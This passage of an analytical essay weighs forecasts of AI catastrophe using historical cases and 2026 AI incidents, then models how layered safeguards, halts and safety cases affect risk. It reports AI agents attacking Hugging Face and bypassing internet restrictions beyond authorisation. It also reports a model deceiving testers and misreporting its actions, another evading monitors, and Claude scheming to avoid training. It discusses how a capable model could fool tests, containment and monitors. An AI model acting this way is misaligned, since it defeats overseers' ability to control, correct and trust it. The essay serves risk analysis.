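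Pessimism about Apollo may also have led NASA to make the missions safer than predicted. In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, Jones credits Apollo's success to a strong awareness of its dangers, especially after a fire killed three astronauts on the launch pad in 1967. He thinks NASA then drew the wrong lesson and abandoned risk analysis, which led it to accept a much more dangerous design for the shuttle. NASA's former head of reliability thought that careful design, not statistics, had made Apollo safe. Both explanations could be true, since people can respond to a danger without believing any numerical estimate of it.

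### Mortgage securities before 2008

In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans and sold shares in the repayments. Investors in the junior shares took the first losses, so those in the senior shares lost money only if a great many borrowers defaulted around the same time. Rating agencies gave many of the senior shares AAA, their highest grade. Banks then bundled the riskier shares from many such deals into new securities called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), and the agencies rated large parts of those AAA too.

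Nate Silver described the result in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), three years before his Trump forecast. The rating agency Standard & Poor's had estimated that AAA-rated CDOs had a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years. About 28% defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted rate. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that the rating agency Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006.

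The agencies allowed for some connection between defaults, but far too little. Ignoring a shared cause made the answer fifteen times too low in the earlier example with five safeguards, and the error can be far larger when the separate probabilities are small. If five loans each have a 5% chance of defaulting and are independent, the chance that all five default is 1 in 3.2 million. If there is a 5% chance of a national fall in house prices that would raise each loan's risk to 50%, the chance that all five default is about 1 in 640, which is 5,000 times higher, even though each loan's overall risk is still 5%.

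Besides underestimating correlation, the rating agencies set the default probabilities for individual loans too low, because lenders had become careless about who could repay. The agencies also earned their fees from the banks whose products they rated. Still, this is the clearest of the historical cases in which people multiplied probabilities and got a tiny result because they underestimated a common cause. A forecaster who thinks AI catastrophe needs five separate failures has reason to look for a single cause that could produce several of them, as falling house prices made many loans default together.

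### Nuclear explosions and famine

In December 1960, the physicist and novelist C. P. Snow told American scientists that nuclear bombs were certain to go off within ten years if the nuclear arms race continued. He argued in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, the published version of his speech, that if enough countries made enough bombs, some would explode through accident, folly or madness, and that it hardly mattered which. This argument is disjunctive because any of several causes could set off any of many bombs.

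No nuclear weapon has exploded since then except in tests. For such an explosion to be 95% likely within ten years, the risk would have to be about 26% a year. At that rate, the chance of having none from 1960 to 2026 is less than one in a hundred million, but at 1% a year it is 52%. The record is therefore strong evidence against Snow's certainty, but it can't show that the danger was negligible. Four weeks after his speech, an American bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over North Carolina. A government engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a major catastrophe.

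Snow's claim was also conditional. He offered his audience a choice between the risks of an arms agreement, beginning with a ban on nuclear tests, and certain disaster without one. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all tests except those underground, so Snow could say that the world had taken his advice. This defence is only partly convincing, because most of what he expected to happen without an agreement happened anyway. China tested a bomb in 1964, and the number of warheads in the world nearly doubled during the 1960s. It is also hard to credit Snow with the treaty, since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened the American and Soviet governments far more than any speech could.

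The biologist Paul Ehrlich hedged less in *The Population Bomb* (1968). He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs" that governments might start. He also described three possible futures, all terrible, and challenged readers to come up with a more optimistic one. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly challenge optimists to say how humanity will survive AI.

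Famines killed a few million people in the 1970s, far fewer than Ehrlich predicted, in large part because farmers adopted new varieties of wheat and rice that produced much more grain. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. People were already carrying out the more optimistic story when Ehrlich issued his challenge.

Ehrlich's book can't have caused that change, because India had imported the new seed in bulk two years before the book came out. Earlier alarm about famine probably helped, by persuading governments and charities to pay for the research and the seed. But Ehrlich can't use this as a defence the way Snow can use the test ban, because Ehrlich had said that no such effort would be enough.

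### What famous cases can show

These cases suggest specific ways a forecast can go wrong. The reactor study left out what confused operators might do, the rating agencies underestimated a common cause, and Ehrlich dismissed a remedy that was already working. The cases can't show how often forecasts of either kind go wrong, because most of them, like Silver's Trump forecast, are famous because they failed. If engineers correctly estimated a 1% risk for each of 1,000 dams, about ten dams would fail, and historians would write about those ten and forget the other 990, even though all the estimates were equally good. Warnings of disaster are also hard to judge in hindsight, because one that leads people to remove the danger soon looks like a false alarm.

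A fairer test would compare every estimate a particular method had produced with what happened. The credit rating agencies rated tens of thousands of securities, but most of the failures had the same cause, so they are closer to one test than to thousands. The losses show that the agencies were badly unprepared for a national fall in house prices, but they are much weaker evidence about how likely such a fall had been.

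A single outcome distinguishes better between two forecasts when they are further apart. Suppose someone is evenly divided between Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% for catastrophe by 2070 and Soares's 77% for the same premises. If 2070 arrives without a catastrophe, they should become about 80% confident in Carlsmith's figure, which leaves a one in five chance that Soares was right about the odds and humanity was lucky. The shuttle record is much more conclusive because there were 135 flights and the two estimates differed by a factor of 1,000.

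Records of machines can give a rough idea of how much a risk estimate may leave out. Benjamin and colleagues compare the total early risk of several systems with the part that came from known dangers. The ratio was about 1 for the American Delta rocket, which engineers developed from an earlier model, 3 for the Atlas rocket, 4 to 10 for nuclear reactors, and 10 for the Soviet rockets Molniya and Soyuz, which were new designs built in a hurry. If Bentham's Bulldog missed as much as the reactor study did, his 2.6% would become 10% to 26%. Companies are also building AI, a new technology, in a hurry, which is a reason to take the higher ratios seriously. But nobody knows whether these ratios apply to arguments about AI, and they can't apply to an estimate that is already high, since four times 77% is more than 100%.

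The same data support part of the pessimists' case about first attempts. Across the rocket families with at least five launches between 1957 and 1999, 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with about 7% of all launches. Engineers achieved most of that improvement by studying rockets that had exploded, which Soares doubts will be possible with a superintelligence.

### Why past extinction forecasts all failed

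People who doubt the danger from AI sometimes point out that others have predicted the end of humanity many times and have always been wrong. But the record could not look any different, because nobody would be here to count a prediction that had come true.

If 1,000 civilisations each hear ten separate warnings of extinction, and each warning has a 20% chance of being right, about 107 of the civilisations will survive all ten. If each warning has a 1% chance, about 904 will survive. In both cases, historians in every surviving civilisation will find that all ten warnings were false.

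Philosophers disagree about what those historians should conclude. On one view, they should take their own existence for granted, because only survivors can ask the question. The record then provides no evidence about how reliable the warnings were. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom use similar reasoning to argue that people who judge risk from history will underestimate the risk of disasters that leave no observers. On another view, survival is evidence like any other. A civilisation is about eight times as likely to survive if the warnings are 1% reliable as it is if they are 20% reliable, so survivors should favour the lower figure.

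A forecast of catastrophe by a certain date was wrong if the date passed without one. In 1910 some people feared that gas from the tail of Halley's comet would poison everyone on Earth. The gas was much too thin to hurt anyone, as astronomers said at the time, so we can judge that forecast without considering that only survivors could look back on it. People can examine the proposed mechanism of an AI catastrophe in the same way, though there is much less agreement about the science.

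Sceptics have better evidence in failed forecasts of disasters that most people would have survived. Snow's nuclear explosions and Ehrlich's famine would both have left many witnesses, so the fact that neither happened counts against the people who were sure of them. To argue from this against forecasts of catastrophe in general, a sceptic would need a complete list of such forecasts, including the ones that came true, not just the ones people remember because they were embarrassing.

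## What present AI systems and institutions show about the disputed steps

There is no record of superintelligent systems comparable to the shuttle's 135 flights. But AI companies' tests and accidents in 2026 bear on three questions that divide the low estimates from the high ones: whether ordinary training produces aligned systems, whether people notice failures before they do great harm, and whether near misses lead to a strong response. Bentham's Bulldog gives ordinary training a 70% chance of working and, if no alignment method works, gives people a 60% chance of shutting the dangerous systems down. Harms and Soares are far more pessimistic about both.

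### Whether ordinary training works

In late September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported opposite results within a week of each other. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which tests how a model acts in roughly 2,000 simulated situations (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). Opus 5.5 was much less likely than other recent models to overstep its instructions or do things that are hard to reverse. Anthropic had also made its alignment testing harder by adding longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents.

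Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes trials in which it wrote code and operated a computer. Without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products, Opus 5.5 refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model tested. It also helped with legitimate security work at the highest rate, so Anthropic may have made it more willing to help with everything. The low refusal rate shows that training hadn't fully produced the behaviour Anthropic wanted, although helping a criminal is very different from plotting to take over.

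METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also tested Opus 5.5 before its release (METR 2026). It looked at how much the model could speed up AI research and did not try to assess the model's alignment, so its evaluation can't confirm the audit.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but shelved it after internal tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done, according to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks. This persistence may be connected to the unauthorised actions, since a system that keeps trying has more opportunities to exceed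 its authorisation.

Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had seemed in OpenAI's tests to respect safety restrictions more often than the model before it, as eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports. OpenAI therefore produced a better-behaved model and then a worse-behaved one, although it was trying to make both safe.

This is moderate evidence for Harms's view that developers can't rely on ordinary training. It is much weaker evidence that training will produce systems that try to take over, because GPT-6.1 Astra's known faults were misleading reports and unauthorised steps during tasks people had given it.

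OpenAI plans to train the same underlying model further and use it in later versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. If a later version passes the tests, the result will be harder to interpret than a pass at the first attempt, because the extra training might have removed either the deception or only the signs of it that the tests detect. Soares fears developers will remove only the signs in much more dangerous systems.

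### What weak systems reveal about strong ones

Even a perfect audit wouldn't convince Harms that a model was aligned, since he thinks present systems look friendly mostly because they are weak. He also argues that training on human approval teaches a system what its raters like, which may differ from what is good. If slaveholders had trained an AI this way, it would have learned to argue for slavery. (He later accepted that part of this criticism may miss its target, because Bentham's Bulldog was probably using "RLHF" to mean today's alignment methods in general.)

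Bentham's Bulldog thinks that if training produced catastrophic aims by default, existing systems would already be seriously considering takeover in their written reasoning. Harms doesn't expect this yet, because thoughts of world domination earn no reward in training and he thinks most current systems know too little about their situation to come up with the idea themselves. He expects smaller signs first, such as a system gaining resources or avoiding shutdown within a single task. His examples include a research system that tampered with its environment to give itself more time, and a case in which Claude schemed to avoid training that conflicted with its values.

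OpenAI's worst known incident fits this prediction fairly well. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, hundreds of its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without authorisation. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The agents sought access they weren't supposed to have because it was useful for their task, much as Bostrom's argument about gathering resources would suggest. But trying to get a better score is very different from trying to disempower humanity, and the incident doesn't show that the first leads to the second.

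The reply to Harms is that even weak systems provide evidence about what training does. Bentham's Bulldog points out that reinforcement learning has produced agents that behave well in training and rarely slip up. Harms himself observes that AI systems behave better as they become clever enough to work out what their trainers want. If systems behaved well only because they were weak, more capable ones should behave worse, yet Opus 5.5 is more capable than Opus 5 and behaved better on the audit.

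How reassuring a good audit result is depends on how a badly aligned system would score. Suppose someone starts with Bentham's Bulldog's 70% probability that ordinary training works, and thinks a good audit result is 90% likely if it does.

| Chance of a good result if ordinary training doesn't work | Confidence in ordinary training after a good result |
|---|---|
| 45% | 82% |
| 85% | 71% |

The first row applies to a system that can't tell a test from real use, and the second to one that can and is capable of a treacherous turn. The same audit score therefore becomes weaker evidence as systems get better at recognising tests.

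Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four reasons for thinking that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere, including its experience with earlier, weaker models and its assessment of the current ones. Anthropic acknowledges that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

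The second possibility could undermine both reasons at once, since people learn about earlier and current models partly by testing them. Anthropic also relies on its safeguards, but it considers it only "somewhat likely" that they would prevent a catastrophe if its models had hidden misalignment. Most of the reassurance therefore has to come from the claim that the models don't have it.

The good behaviour of present systems therefore supports Bentham's Bulldog only weakly. It would be stronger evidence if researchers could show that a model with bad aims usually fails the tests these systems pass.

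### Whether people notice failures in time

OpenAI discovered GPT-6.1 Astra's faults before releasing it, roughly as Carlsmith expected developers to do. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he criticised the image of people pressing a "big red deploy button" once and hoping for the best. He expected developers to try systems in limited settings, see what goes wrong and restrict the systems when necessary.

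The attack on Hugging Face, which took place from 11 to 13 July, is less encouraging. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Asianet Newsable reports that later investigations found similar unauthorised attempts to reach systems run by the United Nations and the Australian government. Rai reports that OpenAI was still reviewing what its newer models had done during testing and had warned that it might find more incidents.

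These discoveries also affected Anthropic's view of the risk. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 cited the company's assessment that its most capable generally available model posed "very low" alignment risk. By 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had raised the rating to "low", partly because of recently disclosed incidents. Neither label has a probability attached, so the change could be a small adjustment or a tenfold increase.

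OpenAI says it now monitors everything GPT-6 Astra and similar models do in internal use, including their written reasoning, and that a model must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. Asianet Newsable reports that new software should flag unusual behaviour by agents within 15 minutes. That would be much faster than a week, provided the software recognises the behaviour as unusual.

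GPT-6 Astra may be harder to supervise, though. eWeek reports that it has more control than earlier models over what appears in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade monitors under adversarial conditions. A model can behave better on average and still be harder to supervise. Suppose one model misbehaves 100 times a month and monitors catch 90% of the cases, while the next misbehaves 60 times a month and monitors catch 70%. Detected incidents fall from 90 to 42 a month, but undetected ones rise from 10 to 18.

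So far, people have noticed the known failures before they caused anything close to a catastrophe. This moderately favours Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog on failures that leave obvious traces. It provides almost no evidence about a system that deliberately hides its aims, since people wouldn't have noticed a successful deception.

Bentham's Bulldog also argues that an AI system would have to pass through stages in which it had similar desires but couldn't yet take over. Harms accepts that there will be such a period but doubts that people will be frightened enough to act in time.

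### Whether near misses lead to a strong response

In 2021, Soares predicted that society would squander any warning it received from AI, writing that it "probably won't even make a dent in the institutional inertia" behind AI research. He expected commercial interests to keep the work going and people to make excuses, for example that a system made its mistake only because it was too stupid.

The companies responded more strongly in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks while it improved how it isolated and monitored its systems. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August under stricter rules. OpenAI also slowed work on GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*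 (2026). This may have been the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model because of such concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that days before OpenAI announced its training pause, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough to continue. In September, however, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier". According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), he wants AI to advance slowly enough for safety practices to stay ahead of its abilities, while remaining competitive with China. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman also supported a slower pace.

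OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models again, after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The pause was still in force when the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September. Soares had predicted that competition would push developers into releasing systems with obvious faults. OpenAI held this one back just before its annual developer conference, on the same day Anthropic launched a new model. That counts against his prediction, though OpenAI had less to lose by waiting because it already had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

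There are also signs that the response didn't go very far. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's appeal and has since introduced Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's review of the newer model's system card, cites METR's estimate that AI is making AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly as much as 3 times. At 1.9 times the speed, the company does a year's research in a little over six months, which leaves governments less time to react to each new warning.

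Governments have done less than the companies. Asianet Newsable reports that a US Senate subcommittee scheduled a hearing on rogue AI agents, and that Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks. The Associated Press reported in September that President Trump and several leading technology companies had signed an accord on AI safety. The accord is voluntary, and Trump also promised never to "stifle" AI.

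None of this is close to the shutdown and worldwide ban that Bentham's Bulldog gives a 60% chance. But he was thinking of a more serious warning. When Harms asked him for the smallest one that might be enough, he suggested the first murder by an AI, or an AI's involvement in a long-standing criminal enterprise. The Hugging Face attack, which lasted three days, was neither, so his prediction remains untested. Carlsmith predicted a strong reaction to a disaster far larger than any of these.

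Bentham's Bulldog and Carlsmith both cite Chernobyl as a precedent for a strong reaction to an AI accident. Harms replies that many nuclear plants stayed open and that countries are still building more. If the reaction to an AI accident were similar, development might slow in some countries and continue in others. This could give researchers more time, but it wouldn't be a worldwide ban.

The evidence therefore counts clearly against Soares's claim that warnings won't make a dent, and moderately supports his and Harms's doubts about governments. A president who promises not to slow AI after one set of incidents could still change his mind after a deadly one, but a lasting global ban also requires rival countries to agree. Someone persuaded by this might lower the chance of a successful shutdown from 60% to 40%, which would raise Bentham's Bulldog's total from 2.6% to 3.9%. If they also lowered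 the chance that ordinary training works from 70% to 50% because of OpenAI's difficulties, the total would be 6.5%.

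## How the two views change which interventions look worthwhile

When one probability in Bentham's Bulldog's five-step estimate changes, the effect on his total depends on the other four. Similarly, when a research grant or a new law makes one safeguard more likely to work, the effect on humanity's chance of survival depends on how well the other safeguards work and on whether survival needs all of them or only one.

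Suppose there are n safeguards, which succeed independently with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and somebody raises p₁ by an amount d. If survival needs every safeguard to succeed, the improvement matters only when all the others succeed:

$$\text{gain} = d \times p_2 \times p_3 \times \dots \times p_n$$

If one success is enough, the improvement matters only when all the others fail:

$$\text{gain} = d \times (1-p_2) \times (1-p_3) \times \dots \times (1-p_n)$$

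Soares's example of a survival list includes three items with probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. If survival needs all three, raising the 75% to 85% adds three percentage points (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6) to the chance of survival, from 22.5% to 25.5%. If one is enough, the same change adds two points (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4), from 95% to 97%.

These gains are similar in percentage points but very different as shares of the remaining risk. The risk falls by about 4% when survival needs all three (from 77.5% to 74.5%) and by 40% when one is enough (from 5% to 3%). A donor should compare the percentage points, because they measure how much the probability of survival rises.

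| Improvement | Gain if survival needs all three | Gain if one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 4.5 points | 1.0 point |
| 75% to 85% | 3.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 60% to 70% | 3.75 points | 1.25 points |
| All three together | 13.2 points | 3.2 points |

If survival requires every safeguard to work, adding ten percentage points to one safeguard's chance of working helps most when that safeguard is the weakest. Improving all three together helps more than the sum of the separate gains (11.25 points). If one working safeguard is enough, the same ten points help most on the strongest, and improving all three helps less than the sum of the separate gains because the improvements partly duplicate one another.

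Piecemeal work looks especially unrewarding when survival has many requirements. If each of Soares's sixteen conditions has an 85% chance of being met, raising one to 95% adds less than a percentage point to the chance of survival. Raising all sixteen to 95% increases the chance of survival from 7% to 44%.

### A halt or many measures at once

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. A simple model treats a halt as a separate route to survival. If s is the chance of survival without a halt, raising the probability of a lasting halt by ten percentage points raises the chance of survival by 0.1 × (1 − s). That is more than nine points for Soares, who puts survival below 10%, but 0.3 points for Bentham's Bulldog, who thinks humanity has about a 97% chance even if somebody builds superintelligence. Even if they agreed on how likely a campaign for a halt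 was to succeed, their estimates of its value would differ by a factor of roughly thirty.

Bentham's Bulldog complained that readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would conclude that everything except a ban is futile. Harms replied that MIRI has long made alignment research a priority and that he does such research himself. He wants the world to "brake hard" until researchers are less confused, and he describes a ban as a way to give alignment time to catch up.

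If survival needs both time and good research, someone who calls for a halt to gain time should value alignment research more highly, because a halt would make that research more useful. In Soares's example, there is a 50% chance of having enough time to prepare and a 60% chance of a competent research culture. Raising the chance of a competent research culture by ten points adds 3.75 points to the chance of survival. If a halt first raised the chance of having enough time to 80%, the same improvement in research would add six points.

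The philosopher William MacAskill prefers an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach. In a comment on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, he puts the risk of AI takeover between 1% and 40%. He thinks many technical and political measures would each help a little, including ways to slow AI down at the critical stage, and that many of them are easy wins.

He worries that the case for a halt could draw people away from those measures or make them give up. He tried to persuade someone who took the risk very seriously to start funding AI safety. This person could have doubled charitable spending in the field, but the conversation failed because they equated AI safety with stopping AI development, which they thought would never happen.

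Another commenter answered that MacAskill's easy wins aren't wins, because they are unlikely to bring the risk below 50%, let alone to a comfortable 0.1%. But an improvement can be valuable even if it is far from sufficient. When all three safeguards are necessary, each single improvement in the table leaves the chance of survival below 30% but raises it by at least three percentage points. Work without a halt is nearly worthless only if the chance that everything else goes right is close to zero. If that chance is 2%, a ten-point improvement adds only 0.2 points to the chance of survival. MacAskill doesn't see how anyone can be confident of a figure that low, particularly if AI systems help with the research and people find ways to gain more time.

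He also points out that someone could consistently put the risk at 10% and believe that only a global moratorium would reduce it, though he knows nobody who holds that view. So the size of the risk doesn't settle what to do about it. *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of the book, argues that even mildly different stories of AI takeover call for substantively different research and policies.

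### Layers of defence

The case for using many measures is strongest if each can stop a catastrophe that gets past the others. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides protection against extinction into three layers. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from reaching a global scale, and resilience keeps some people alive if it does.

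*Defense in depth*, a short forum entry, explains that if the chances of a disaster getting past each layer of defense multiply, halving any one of them halves the total risk. Suppose a disaster has a 20% chance of starting, then a 10% chance of spreading worldwide, and then a 5% chance of killing everyone. The risk of extinction is 0.1%, and halving any of the three figures reduces it to 0.05%. A layer that already works well can therefore deserve as much attention as a weak one, provided that halving its failure rate takes about as much effort.

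Resilience helps less against AI than against an asteroid. A shelter might keep people alive through an engineered pandemic, but it wouldn't give them back control of a world AI systems had taken over, and permanent loss of control also counts as a catastrophe here.

### Whether alignment techniques fail together

Layers add much less protection if they tend to fail together. To find out whether alignment techniques do, Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined seven real or proposed ones and asked which of seven conditions could defeat each:

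- developers won't pay the cost of safety, such as weaker performance
- AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps
- models start pretending to be aligned early in training
- AI systems collude
- training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave widely
- judging work is about as hard as doing it
- lessons from alignment training carry over to new situations in dangerous ways

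| Technique | How it works | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People rate a model's answers | Everything except cost and collusion |
| AI feedback | An AI rates the answers using written principles | Everything except cost |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | Everything except cost |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue before a human judge | Everything except early pretence (cost is unclear) |
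| Representation engineering | Researchers alter how a model represents concepts such as honesty | Early pretence, dangerous carry-over |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost (sudden progress and collusion are unclear) |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, then uses the results to train a stronger one | Cost, dangerous carry-over |

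Dung and Mai are less favourable to Scientist AI and iterated amplification in their discussion than in this summary. In the discussion, they count extreme capability as a problem for Scientist AI and say that iterated amplification may be vulnerable to deception and collusion.

The three cheapest techniques, RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, share almost all their weaknesses, so using them together may add little protection. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since dangerous carry-over is the only listed condition that could defeat both. But nobody knows whether debate works in practice or whether the two can be combined in a leading model.

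A less reliable technique can be the better addition if its failures overlap less with those of existing methods. Suppose an existing method fails 20% of the time. Adding a method that fails 10% of the time, but only when the existing one also fails, leaves a 10% chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, independently of the first, leaves a 6% chance.

Dung and Mai stress that their analysis is exploratory, and it doesn't measure any correlations. Even if sudden progress could defeat two techniques, they won't necessarily fail together, because sudden progress may not happen and might defeat only one of them. The analysis also leaves out monitoring, testing for dangerous behaviour, and government controls, which Dung and Mai consider promising additional layers because they work so differently from training methods.

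### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

OpenAI proposed a combination of this kind in September 2026, shortly after pausing the training of its most capable models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Regulators of dangerous industries have long relied on such arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any developer continues a reinforcement learning run on a leading model. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

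The guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* cover three kinds of safeguard. In alignment training, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating and should track whether models recognise tests. For containment, they should use isolated environments and repeatedly attack them to find gaps. For monitoring, they should watch agents live and keep records that nobody can alter. The guidelines apply only to training, not to a company's later use or sale of the model.

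If alignment tests, containment and monitoring work as separate layers, a model has to misbehave, escape and go unnoticed before it can do serious harm outside the company. But a highly capable model could weaken all three layers at once by behaving well in tests, finding gaps in its containment and hiding its actions from monitors. Cutting a computer off from the internet is a useful layer to add because it depends less on the model's aims than an alignment test does.

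According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. But they would all rely on the same document, so a flaw its writers missed could get past all of them.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wasn't sure the plan would be enough but thought it would be far ahead of existing practice if OpenAI fully carried it out. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases. It also said, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that the attack on Hugging Face had shown why it shouldn't rely on isolation alone. It now relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system controls after release.

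### Improving what several safeguards depend on

In the beta-factor model, as engineers add safeguards, failures from a shared cause soon account for most of the remaining risk. By the same reasoning, one broad improvement can be worth more than several narrow ones, whether survival requires every safeguard to work or only one.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI advances too fast for companies and governments to keep up. Each of three safeguards fails 80% of the time if that happens and 10% of the time otherwise. One option is to improve all three safeguards, which would halve their failure rates, but only if AI advances more slowly, because rushed developers won't have time to use the improvements. Another is to halve the chance that AI advances too fast.

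| What people do | Survival if it needs all three | Survival if one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.1% | 79.5% |
| Improve all three safeguards, but only in the unhurried world | 51.8% | 79.5% |
| Halve the chance of a rush | 58.5% | 89.7% |
| Halve one safeguard's failures in both worlds | 47.1% | 89.7% |

On either view, preventing the rush is worth more than all three narrow improvements. When one success is enough, the narrow improvements barely reduce the risk, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from cases where the rush happens. More competent institutions would have the same kind of effect as preventing the rush if incompetence made the safeguards fail together.

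The last row is an exception. If one success is enough, a single safeguard that also improves in the rushed world is worth as much as halving the chance of a rush. So people who can't slow AI down still have good reason to look for safeguards that would work in a rush.

Dung and Mai reach a similar conclusion about politics. Because sudden or extreme AI progress may cause most of the techniques they examined to fail, they think political ways of shaping AI development could be "enormously valuable". They also want governments to make developers more willing and able to pay for safety. They suggest that publicly funded projects could afford techniques that competing companies would reject.

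OpenAI's leaders have also proposed broad measures. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared standards that limit how far AI may surpass human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, but companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Common rules would make caution less of a competitive disadvantage, which could help several safeguards at once. But the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits, and OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that the company's preferred measure of ability is hard to compare between companies.

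Broad measures can also do broad harm. MacAskill fears that concentrating AI development in very few hands, in order to control it, would make it easier for a group of people to seize power. He supports slowing AI once it starts to speed up its own development, but he leans slightly towards thinking that faster progress before then would help. He argues that it would alert society earlier and that a shortage of computing power would do more to restrain the later acceleration. Both he and Harms want researchers to have more time with the systems that matter most, but Harms wants to slow down now.
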